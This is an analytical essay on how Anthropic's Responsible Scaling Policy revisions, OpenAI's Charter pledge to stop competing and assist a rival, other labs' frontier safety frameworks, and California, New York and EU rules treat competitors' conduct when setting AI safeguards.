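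In the top row, the rivals' safety makes no difference because none of them has a comparable model or is about to develop one. In the bottom-right cell, Anthropic is in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic considers this situation likely and rewrote its policy to prepare for it.

The empty cell also covers more situations than the table suggests. Both promises require evidence, and Anthropic may not have enough to know whether it is ahead or whether its competitors are safe. Without that evidence, neither promise would apply in a close race, even if every developer were careful but secretive rather than one of them being reckless.

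Some duties remain even there. Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, so its minimum standard for those risks is fixed, unlike the one in OpenAI's section 4.3, which can change. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic's plan consists mostly of projects and reports rather than a set level of security.

Anthropic also has to explain itself. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If it considers the absolute risk from AI across the industry high, and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, the report must cover:

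- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, but if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises a full external review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions.

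These rules are much better than those in OpenAI's section 4.2, which doesn't specifically require disclosure. But Anthropic itself decides whether the absolute risk is high and whether the comparison played a major role. The external reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a model.

### Later versions

In version 3.1, released on 2 April 2026, five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic added to Appendix A that the commitments do not prevent it from holding back a model in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety even in cases the appendix does not cover. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that this was already true of version 3.0 and that the new wording only clarifies it.

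The addition fills the empty cell with a statement of intent. It is a useful correction, because a reader of version 3.0 might have thought that Anthropic would never stop in a close race. But any company is free to pause, and Anthropic would keep this promise even if it considered a pause and decided against it. Anthropic has since used that freedom to delay the initial training of its next model in late 2026.

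Anthropic left the three scenarios unchanged in later versions but strengthened oversight somewhat. Version 3.2, of 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic previously had to share completely unredacted reports with all staff with regular clearance, but version 3.4 requires it to share them with only 200 employees or more. The remaining staff receive a version with minimal redactions, so fewer people inside the company can now check whether a comparison with rivals supports the decision.

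Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest, though further changes may be coming. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in an October roadmap that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of development. It is not yet known whether that addition would depend on what competitors do.

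### The case for the change

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that, given the rapid advance of AI, it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer quoted him in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, which says that Anthropic replaced its explicit references to pausing with softer language. That description leaves out the two promises of delay in Appendix A.

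Kaplan's argument is a good reason for an exception for races against careless rivals, but Anthropic already had one. Previously, Anthropic would pause unless a competitor's carelessness gave it a reason not to. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay only if it is well ahead or all relevant competitors are careful. The change matters most when Anthropic knows little about its competitors, because the old policy required a pause in that case and the new one doesn't. Competition alone does not justify this change. Anthropic would also have to show that its old exception was too narrow, for example because it could never have gathered enough evidence to use it.

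The argument also depends on how much influence a developer loses when it falls behind. Amodei's account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggests that the loss is smaller than the introduction to version 3.0 implies. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers and so push other companies to adopt them. He writes that this works better for the leading company but still works somewhat for others, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, Anthropic would lose some influence by pausing, but the pause would also reduce the pressure on other developers to hurry.

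Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in his reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that if Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, they are not worth speeding up the whole industry to spread. This objection depends on whether his pessimism about those practices is justified. Anthropic can also answer that a company in second place keeps more influence than one that has stopped for two years, but Amodei does not say how far behind a developer could fall before losing that influence.

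Amodei also writes that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He attaches no condition about rivals, so he promises more in his essay than Anthropic does in Appendix A. However, he does not hold that belief, and no procedure in the policy is tied to this promise.

Karnofsky defended the rewrite on different grounds. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and ambitious goals are a better approach. Anthropic's experience gives this view some support. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that these violations of precise rules posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility.

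Anthropic has had some success with the new goals too. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months early. The target was to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. But Anthropic could reach this goal by doing more work, without having to hold back a profitable model while a competitor released one. The result is therefore poor evidence of how well a non-binding goal would survive that kind of pressure.

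Karnofsky's argument also concerns a different change from Kaplan's. It supports replacing detailed lists of safeguards with a general demand for a strong argument that Anthropic has contained the risk, but it doesn't support applying that demand only when Anthropic is ahead or its rivals are careful. Anthropic could have left the form of that argument open and still promised never to train or release a highly capable model without one, whatever its rivals did.

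### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The most serious charge against the rewrite comes from Mowshowitz, who argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and so made it harder for others to trust it and for developers and governments to coordinate. He credits the company with admitting the change in advance, but he thinks going back on the promises does harm even if they were not hard commitments.

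Anthropic has a defence on a literal reading. It had always said it would revise the policy, and had warned that its commitments might not last if other developers made none. It published the new version before the situation it feared had arisen, and it did not go ahead with any model that its rules at the time required it to stop.

Still, people relied on more than the policy's exact wording. Version 2.2 opens with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while the relaxation clause is in a footnote. Employees who joined Anthropic because of the commitment, or officials who treated it as a model for regulation, could reasonably have expected Anthropic to keep it even when that became difficult. Anthropic withdrew it once it looked likely to seriously hinder the company's ability to compete, which is when it would have mattered most. Saying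 that Anthropic let people believe it had made a firmer promise seems fairer than saying it violated its policy. But Mowshowitz is right about the effect on trust, because a developer deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's next promise will remember what happened to this one.

In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz describes version 3.0 as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time and a "strong argument" can take many forms. Anthropic could also change the earlier versions at any time. The looseness of "strong argument" is new, and it weakens Appendix A in particular, because both promises of delay depend on whether a developer has made a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic would judge its own argument as well as its competitors'.

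He also cites another critic, Peter Wildeford, who argues that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company does not at least follow its own industry-wide recommendations while it is in the lead. On paper, Anthropic's commitment in the first scenario meets this test for highly capable models. Anthropic has not promised to follow the recommendations for other dangerous models, although it expects to meet several of them.

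Williams and Freund take a position between Anthropic and its critics. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments a company would not keep. They value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, but note that both still rely largely on self-reporting. Their preference for honesty is sensible if Anthropic really would have abandoned the pause under pressure. Nobody can check this, because Anthropic changed the rule first. A company might also keep a promise it had expected to break, if breaking it openly would be embarrassing enough.

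Williams and Freund are also concerned that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. This danger is greater for developers whose rules are still unconditional than for OpenAI, which had published its relaxation clause ten months earlier. Those developers could copy Anthropic's conditions for delay without the Risk Reports and the board's approval, which would give them the same freedom with much less scrutiny.

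## OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and assist another project

Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model ends when a competitor catches up, but OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes a promise that would take effect at about that point. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions, so it committed that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we ...", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

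OpenAI said it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". It gave one example of what might trigger the pledge, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause contains no other details, so its effect depends mostly on how OpenAI interprets a few words.

### What the conditions mean

OpenAI does not define "value-aligned". The obvious standard is its own mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the Charter's other principles, such as avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". A developer with excellent security could fail to meet this standard, for example by planning to give one government sole control of its system.

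"Safety-conscious" looks easier to satisfy, because it describes an attitude. Anthropic's matching clause depends on whether competitors can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. OpenAI's pledge requires only that the other project take the risk seriously, so it could oblige OpenAI to help a developer that cares about safety but hasn't solved the problem. This may be sensible, since such a developer would benefit most from OpenAI's help.

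The phrase "close to building AGI before we do" requires a rival to be both near AGI and ahead of OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI thinks a careful rival has a 55% chance of building AGI within two years. If OpenAI puts its own chance at 40%, the pledge applies. At 60%, it presumably doesn't, although AGI is just as near and the race is just as dangerous. A company that believes it is slightly ahead therefore doesn't have to consider whether its rival is value-aligned.

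Both the forecast and the comparison also depend on what counts as AGI. OpenAI gives no test for its phrase "most economically valuable work", and a company that wanted to delay acting on the pledge could choose a strict one.

The two-year figure is only an example of what a "typical" trigger "might be". A forecast of slightly more than 50% will be wrong almost half the time. If OpenAI stopped because of such a forecast and the other project had not succeeded two years later, the Charter would give no guidance on whether OpenAI could start competing again.

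### Who would decide

The Charter does not specify who makes these judgements or what standard of evidence applies, and it does not require OpenAI to announce them. In 2018 the board of the nonprofit that ran OpenAI would naturally have made the decision. Since October 2025 there have been two boards, one for the nonprofit and one that runs the business, which is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding documents.

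The two boards consist almost entirely of the same people. In September 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees that had opposed the company's restructuring.

Whether the directors may consider shareholders' financial interests depends on how they classify the decision to act on the pledge. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues". On other matters, they must balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's Charter lists the pledge under "Long-term safety", which is a good reason to treat it as a safety issue.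 But leaving a market is also one of the largest commercial decisions a company can make, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security issues".

The Safety and Security Committee could carry out part of the pledge by itself, because it can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. In *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its charitable purpose, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. The memorandum does not mention any power for the committee to make OpenAI assist a competitor.

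### What stopping and assisting would involve

OpenAI could "stop competing" in a narrow sense by no longer training more capable models while still selling the ones it has. This would probably be enough to slow the race, and the income could pay for its help to the other project. In a wider sense, OpenAI would also stop selling AI products, but this would do little more for safety.

As for assistance, Not For Private Gain (2025), in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, suggested that OpenAI could offer computing power, talent and intellectual property to another American company or the government. Each of these is harder to hand over than it was in 2018:

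- Staff: OpenAI can lend researchers to another project, but it can't make them stay there. Those who would rather compete could join a third developer.
- Computing power: OpenAI has contracted to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, as Fortune (2025) reported. Stopping would not cancel that bill, and OpenAI would probably need Microsoft's agreement to pass the capacity on to a competitor.
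- Licences: Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until AGI is verified or 2030, whichever comes first. Even if OpenAI stopped, Microsoft could keep using those methods.
- Merger: the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for any sale of material assets. The nonprofit must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

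When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Its present shareholders have more leverage because they can remove directors of the PBC by a two-thirds vote. However, shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months, so a board that invoked the pledge would have some time to carry it out before those shareholders could remove a majority. Only the nonprofit can appoint new directors.

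Competition law is a further obstacle. A company may generally leave a market on its own, but an agreement between two competitors that one will withdraw is the kind of agreement competition law is meant to prevent. OpenAI's "case-by-case agreements" could closely resemble that. Authorities would also review a merger between two of the few frontier developers. A government that supported the arrangement might find a way to permit it, but if AGI were two years away, a year of legal review would take half the remaining time.

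### How the pledge could end a race

OpenAI's pledge differs from the other clauses in how it applies to a rival that is both capable and careful. The table compares how the clauses apply when a rival is ahead and already has a dangerous model.

| Clause | The rival is careful | The rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's relaxation clause | No effect | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, within limits |
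| Anthropic's lead-dependent delay | No promise to delay | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic's matching clause for highly capable models | Anthropic delays until it matches the rival's safety, if all other relevant rivals are careful too | No promise to delay |
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause | OpenAI stops competing and helps, if AGI is close | No effect |

Anthropic's matching clause makes a race between careful developers safer, but they keep racing. OpenAI's pledge would take one of them out.

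Suppose the leading developer is twelve months from AGI and OpenAI is fifteen months away. The leader would like to spend an extra six months on safety, but then it would take eighteen months and finish after OpenAI. If the leader is sure OpenAI will stop competing, it can take the six months and still finish first. It can also have OpenAI's researchers help with the safety work.

The pledge can slow the leader only if the leader believes it before deciding how fast to go. If OpenAI surprised everyone by honoring it in the last month, that would be too late to change the leader's plans. The pledge also removes only one competitor. If a third developer were sixteen months from AGI, the leader could take just under four extra months instead of six, only one month more than if OpenAI had kept racing.

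The pledge could make the earlier part of the race worse, because OpenAI would help whichever careful project gets close to building AGI first. But few developers would plan around receiving that help, so this effect is probably small compared with the benefit of a slower finish.

### Why doubt can keep it from operating

OpenAI exists partly because its founders did not trust the developer that was leading at the time. In a 2015 email that Not For Private Gain quotes, Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Dario and Daniela Amodei left senior positions at OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. People who are confident that a competitor will handle AGI well have less reason to spend billions building it themselves, so the leaders of frontier developers are likely to be unusually sceptical of each other.

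This scepticism could stop the pledge from working even when the rival is value-aligned. Two careful developers might each be willing to step aside for a project they trusted. But if each thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other is value-aligned, neither will stop, and they will race even though each deserved the other's help. Developers also have a commercial incentive to doubt a rival's values, since doubt gives them a reason to keep their own business.

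OpenAI has limited knowledge of other laboratories' safety standards. This makes its relaxation clause hard to invoke, and it makes it just as hard to conclude that a rival is safety-conscious. Without evidence that a rival is, OpenAI continues to compete under its ordinary rules.

Not For Private Gain, a 2025 open letter, urged the attorneys general to ask whether OpenAI believes that other frontier companies are not mission-aligned, and if so, why. An answer would have made the pledge easier to assess. Vague wording was defensible in 2018, when OpenAI could not know who its competitors would be. It now knows who they are and could publish what a project would have to do to qualify. It could also ask an outside body to judge, which would reduce the suspicion that OpenAI will always decide that its rivals do not qualify.

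### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

In November 2023, days after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei about replacing him and potentially merging the two companies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023). Amodei declined both. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever later told lawyers that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

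The OpenAI board's merger talks with Anthropic do not seem to have been an attempt to apply the pledge, although a merger could count as assistance under the Charter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*, the aim was to recruit Amodei as OpenAI's chief executive. There is no known record of the board citing the Charter, or of anyone arguing that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

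The episode points to a difficulty the Charter doesn't mention, which is that the other project has to accept OpenAI's help. A leading developer might refuse because taking over a large company would distract it, or because it didn't want a recent competitor's staff to see its research. OpenAI could still keep the first half of its promise and stop competing, but it would find that harder to defend to investors if nobody wanted its help.

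### The Charter in the 2025 restructuring

Before October 2025 the pledge had some legal weight. The for-profit arm was a limited liability company whose operating agreement placed its duty to the mission and the Charter's principles above "any obligation to generate a profit". *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a May 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete, quotes this passage and describes the duty as legally binding on the company's management.

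In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that its nonprofit would no longer control. The proposal did not mention the Charter. An open letter in April 2025 listed the Charter's pledge among six safeguards that the plan put at risk, and warned that a PBC could easily abandon the pledge even after announcing that it would honour it. In May OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

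The two attorneys general, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and has its headquarters, then negotiated terms. California signed its memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. The next day, the Delaware Department of Justice announced that Delaware would not object to the restructuring (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts the Charter among the important concessions the states won, quoting a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called it "one of the key concessions that we got". The coalition believes OpenAI has recommitted itself to the pledge, but says the pledge isn't legally binding because it isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

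The memorandum's wording is also weaker than the word "recommitted" suggests. OpenAI agrees that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Publication is the only thing this sentence plainly requires. California could argue that it also relied on the description of those principles, and a court in San Francisco would hear the dispute. California would have a strong case if OpenAI took the Charter down, but a much weaker one if OpenAI left it online and never applied it.

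OpenAI may be able to change the pledge's text. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published" at a web address, which could mean the October 2025 version or whatever appears there later. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of a change to the PBC's mission, but the same paragraph does not cover changes to the Charter. The state could still object to a rewritten pledge, because it relied on what OpenAI had told it when it agreed to the restructuring.

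Nobody else seems well placed to enforce the promise. A project OpenAI failed to help would have no contract with it, and shareholders would mostly be glad that OpenAI had not helped a competitor. The article in Obsolete notes that no Delaware PBC had ever been held liable for neglecting its public purpose. Musk's lawsuit concerned the charitable purpose as a whole, and it is unclear whether either side relied on the stop-and-assist clause.

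### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, Altman published five principles that he said guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the pledge. Euronews reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. *Their principles*, a Substack commentary, calls the pledge the "merge clause" and says it is "gone".

This claim goes further than the evidence. Altman does not state that the new principles replace the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in late June. OpenAI therefore has two statements of principle online, only one of which contains the pledge, and the public has to guess which it would follow. Its agreement with California suggests it would follow the Charter, since OpenAI described the Charter there as the source of the principles the PBC will use.

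The closest equivalent to the pledge in the new text is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He doesn't make this depend on who is ahead or whose values are sound, so OpenAI could act on it in many more situations than the Charter covers. However, he describes a joint pause after which OpenAI continues its work, and he doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing. OpenAI could also drop an expectation more easily than a commitment.

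There may be a principled reason for the change. Altman now warns against a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and wants power to be spread widely. Euronews reports that he compared AGI to a "ring of power" on his personal blog and argued that nobody should have it. The Charter's pledge would have put OpenAI's people and computers behind a single project and left that project with fewer competitors to check it. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also describes a shift from the long-term dangers of AGI to present disputes about power and prosperity.

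This is a serious objection to the pledge, and OpenAI could have made it openly. Altman promises in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but does not explain why he left the pledge out. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in its first annual report on its mission, due that autumn, whether it was still committed to the pledge and what it had done to prepare for it.

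### Whether the trigger has already been met

Altman's own statements support part of the argument that the pledge should already be in force. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He also predicted that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. If he still believes this in January 2027, he will think there is a better-than-even chance that someone will build AGI within two years.

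If AGI is near and several developers are close together, at least one of OpenAI's competitors must be nearly as close to AGI as OpenAI is. Anthropic has its own safety framework and has delayed training its next model. OpenAI's board once thought well enough of Anthropic's chief executive to offer him OpenAI's top job. Someone who accepts the whole argument could conclude that OpenAI should already have stopped competing, or at least begun negotiating.

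OpenAI can reply that its pledge applies only if a particular project is ahead of it, whereas Altman's prediction concerned AGI from any developer, including OpenAI. If there were an 80% chance that one of three evenly matched companies would build AGI within two years, each would have only about a 27% chance of getting there first. OpenAI can also point out that its two-year figure was an example. The board that approached Amodei had just lost confidence in Altman, so its opinion of Anthropic is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leadership thinks now.

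OpenAI could reply that it is ahead, which seems enough to show that the trigger has not clearly been met. This reply would fail if OpenAI came to believe that a careful rival had taken a definite lead. OpenAI could also reply that AGI remains far off because today's models still need people to build their successors. That reply is weaker because the pledge is supposed to take effect about two years before AGI arrives.

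Altman's forecast makes it hard for OpenAI to treat the pledge as a distant concern. An agreement on staff, computing power and intellectual property would take many months to negotiate, and longer if Microsoft or the competition authorities objected. If OpenAI means to keep its promise, it has to choose its criteria and draft the terms before it knows which project it would be assisting.

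## Rivals' conduct in other developers' frameworks and in law

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe what a rival would have to do for them to change their own commitments. Other large developers are less explicit, but most also let rivals' models influence which safeguards they require.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the provision closest to OpenAI's relaxation clause, but with fewer conditions. Microsoft, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), and Amazon, in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, compare a new model with tools that are already available, which can include a rival's model. The main test in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* does not depend on rivals, but they can affect how Meta measures risk. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) does not mention rivals' conduct.

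| Developer | Version and provision | Trigger | Response | Floor | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026; sections 1.3.5, 2.1.2 and 2.2 | A similarly capable model has weaker safeguards or security | May accept weaker safeguards against misuse, or weaker security | Risk must be "acceptable"; matching other models' security can be enough | No duty to publish the comparison |
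| Microsoft | February 2026; section 3 | Existing tools, including downloadable models, offer similar help | May rate its model as less dangerous | Low or medium risk after safeguards | Summary of evaluations |
| Amazon | February 2025; capability thresholds | Public research or tools offer similar help | May treat its model as below the threshold | No release above a threshold without safeguards | Safety reports for new models |
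| Meta | 2, 7 April 2026; section 3.2 and Appendix I | Existing AI models offer similar help in a study | May measure a smaller effect from its own model | Moderate or lower risk after safeguards | Report on each release, with results for comparable models |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | None | None | Risk must be acceptable | None specified |

### Google DeepMind's comparisons

Google DeepMind assesses a model in two stages, as OpenAI does. It first asks whether the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold. For misuse, it measures how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI, so rivals' models can't lower the measured harm at this stage.

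Google then considers whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, based partly on what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if similar models have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. Section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework is much the same, though Google is more open about which outcome the comparison will usually favor.

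Google recommends a level of protection against theft for each threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. But it can accept a lower level if this would "match or exceed" the security of other models with similar capabilities. This is a weaker condition than section 4.3 sets for OpenAI, which has to remain more protective than its rival. Google doesn't specify which model it would use for comparison if there are several, or what evidence it needs about another company's security.

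Google justifies this by saying that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. This is convincing when anyone can download an equally capable model, but less so when Google and its rival both keep their model weights private. Suppose each has a 20% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, independently of the other. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 36%. If Google cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls to 24%, even if the rival does nothing. The benefit would be smaller if thieves who failed to steal Google's model then targeted the rival's.

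Google does not consider other companies' models when judging deployment safeguards for models that could automate AI research or undermine human control. OpenAI's section 4.3 does not make this sensible distinction. Google's comparison of security levels still applies to these models. At the highest threshold, where a model could replace any of Google's teams working to improve AI, Google recommends very strong security but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it.

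Google says it aims to share relevant information with governments, where this would help safety, if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This aim would presumably not apply if Google considered the risk acceptable because of a comparison with other models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack commentary, calls the update an improvement overall but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

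### Baselines that include rivals' models

Microsoft lets rivals' models influence an earlier stage, when it rates a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. It may consider how much help the model gives beyond "currently available tools and information", including open-weights models, which anyone can download. Microsoft could therefore give a model a lower rating because an open-weights model is equally capable, and the stricter safeguards for high-risk models would not apply. OpenAI prevents this by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

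Microsoft promises that if it identifies a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. Unlike Anthropic, it attaches no condition about competitors to this promise. The commitment is therefore firm once Microsoft has identified such a risk, but identifying one depends on a flexible judgement.

Amazon sets its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks by how much help a model gives beyond publicly available research or tools. It has no separate provision for a rival with weak safeguards, but the thresholds still depend on what rivals release, since a publicly available model is itself a tool. As rivals release better models, the same Amazon model adds less to what is already available.

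Meta has tried to keep rivals' chatbots out of its baseline. It counts a catastrophic outcome only if people could not achieve it with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". But one way it measures danger is an uplift study, which compares people who have the new model with a control group who don't, and Meta's glossary allows the control group to use "existing AI models". If those models are good, the control group will do well and Meta's model will seem to add little. The two baselines conflict, and Meta doesn't say which takes precedence.

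Rivals mattered more in the first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025. It covered only models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, so a Meta model that only matched a rival's could have fallen outside the rules. Its main test for a dangerous model was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which is hard to show if a competitor's model could do the same. In version 2, Meta extended the framework to any model trained with a certain amount of computing power, and mostly replaced the old test with whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe.

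Version 2 is less strict in some places. Meta changed its response to a critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and its response to a high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Both changes apply whatever Meta's rivals do.

xAI commits to going ahead only if it finds the risks from its own model acceptable. It collects market analyses and forecasts of general trends, which could include information about competitors, but it doesn't explain how they would affect its decision. Silence of this kind gives xAI more freedom than OpenAI's clause does, since xAI has no floor to stay above and no promise to acknowledge a change.

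### What California and New York require

California's *SB 53* took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which it defines as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they test for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, secure their models' weights and decide on releases.

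They must also publish transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) adds that they must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

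California law requires a developer to comply with its own framework but doesn't set the level of safeguards, so a developer with a weak framework complies by following it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out.

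A framework's precision matters because it is much easier for an attorney general to prove that a company skipped a test it promised to run than to prove that a risk it called acceptable was unacceptable. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but finds that these have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

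A developer can amend its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state doesn't have to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. Wilson Sonsini notes that developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a developer couldn't legally justify a change by falsely claiming that a rival was careless.

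SB 53 limits one use of comparisons. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from dangerous information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer may therefore disregard the risk if a textbook contains the information, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. Anthropic made the same distinction in its 2023 footnote.

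But this rule only determines which risks a framework has to address. The law doesn't stop a developer that has addressed them from choosing weaker safeguards because a rival's are weak. Google DeepMind's approach is compatible with this division, since the company ignores generative AI when it sets its misuse thresholds and considers rivals only afterwards.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in early 2026 to follow California's law closely, including its duty to publish a framework and justify material changes. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed the legislature's original ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have set a legal minimum for every developer's safeguards, whatever its framework allowed.

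### The European Code of Practice

The EU comes closer to setting a minimum standard. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public safety. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

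A signatory writes a framework, sends it to the European Commission's AI Office and publishes a summary if this is necessary to deal with systemic risks. When it changes the framework, it records how and why in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office also receives a report on each model, so it sees considerably more than the public.

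The signatory must also find that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable before it goes ahead. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework based mainly on this chapter, has the same sequence of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them. The test concerns the provider's own model, which suggests an absolute measure of risk. But signatories write their own criteria for what is acceptable, so a signatory could still argue that its model adds little risk beyond that of models rivals have already released, although the AI Office could reject that argument.

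The Code does let a signatory do less evaluation and reporting if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference model must itself have acceptable risks, and the signatory must know enough about it to make the comparison. In practice it will usually be one of the signatory's own earlier models. A careless rival's model would not qualify, so a signatory could not cite it to reduce its obligations, as a developer can under a relaxation clause.

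The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. Departing from a framework is not in itself an offence under the Act, but the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

### OpenAI's separate document for regulators

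These laws give developers a reason to keep detailed promises out of the document that regulators enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European Code. OpenAI says its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

The legal document applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document keeps the 2021 baseline for helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, but has no counterpart to the framework's section 4.3.

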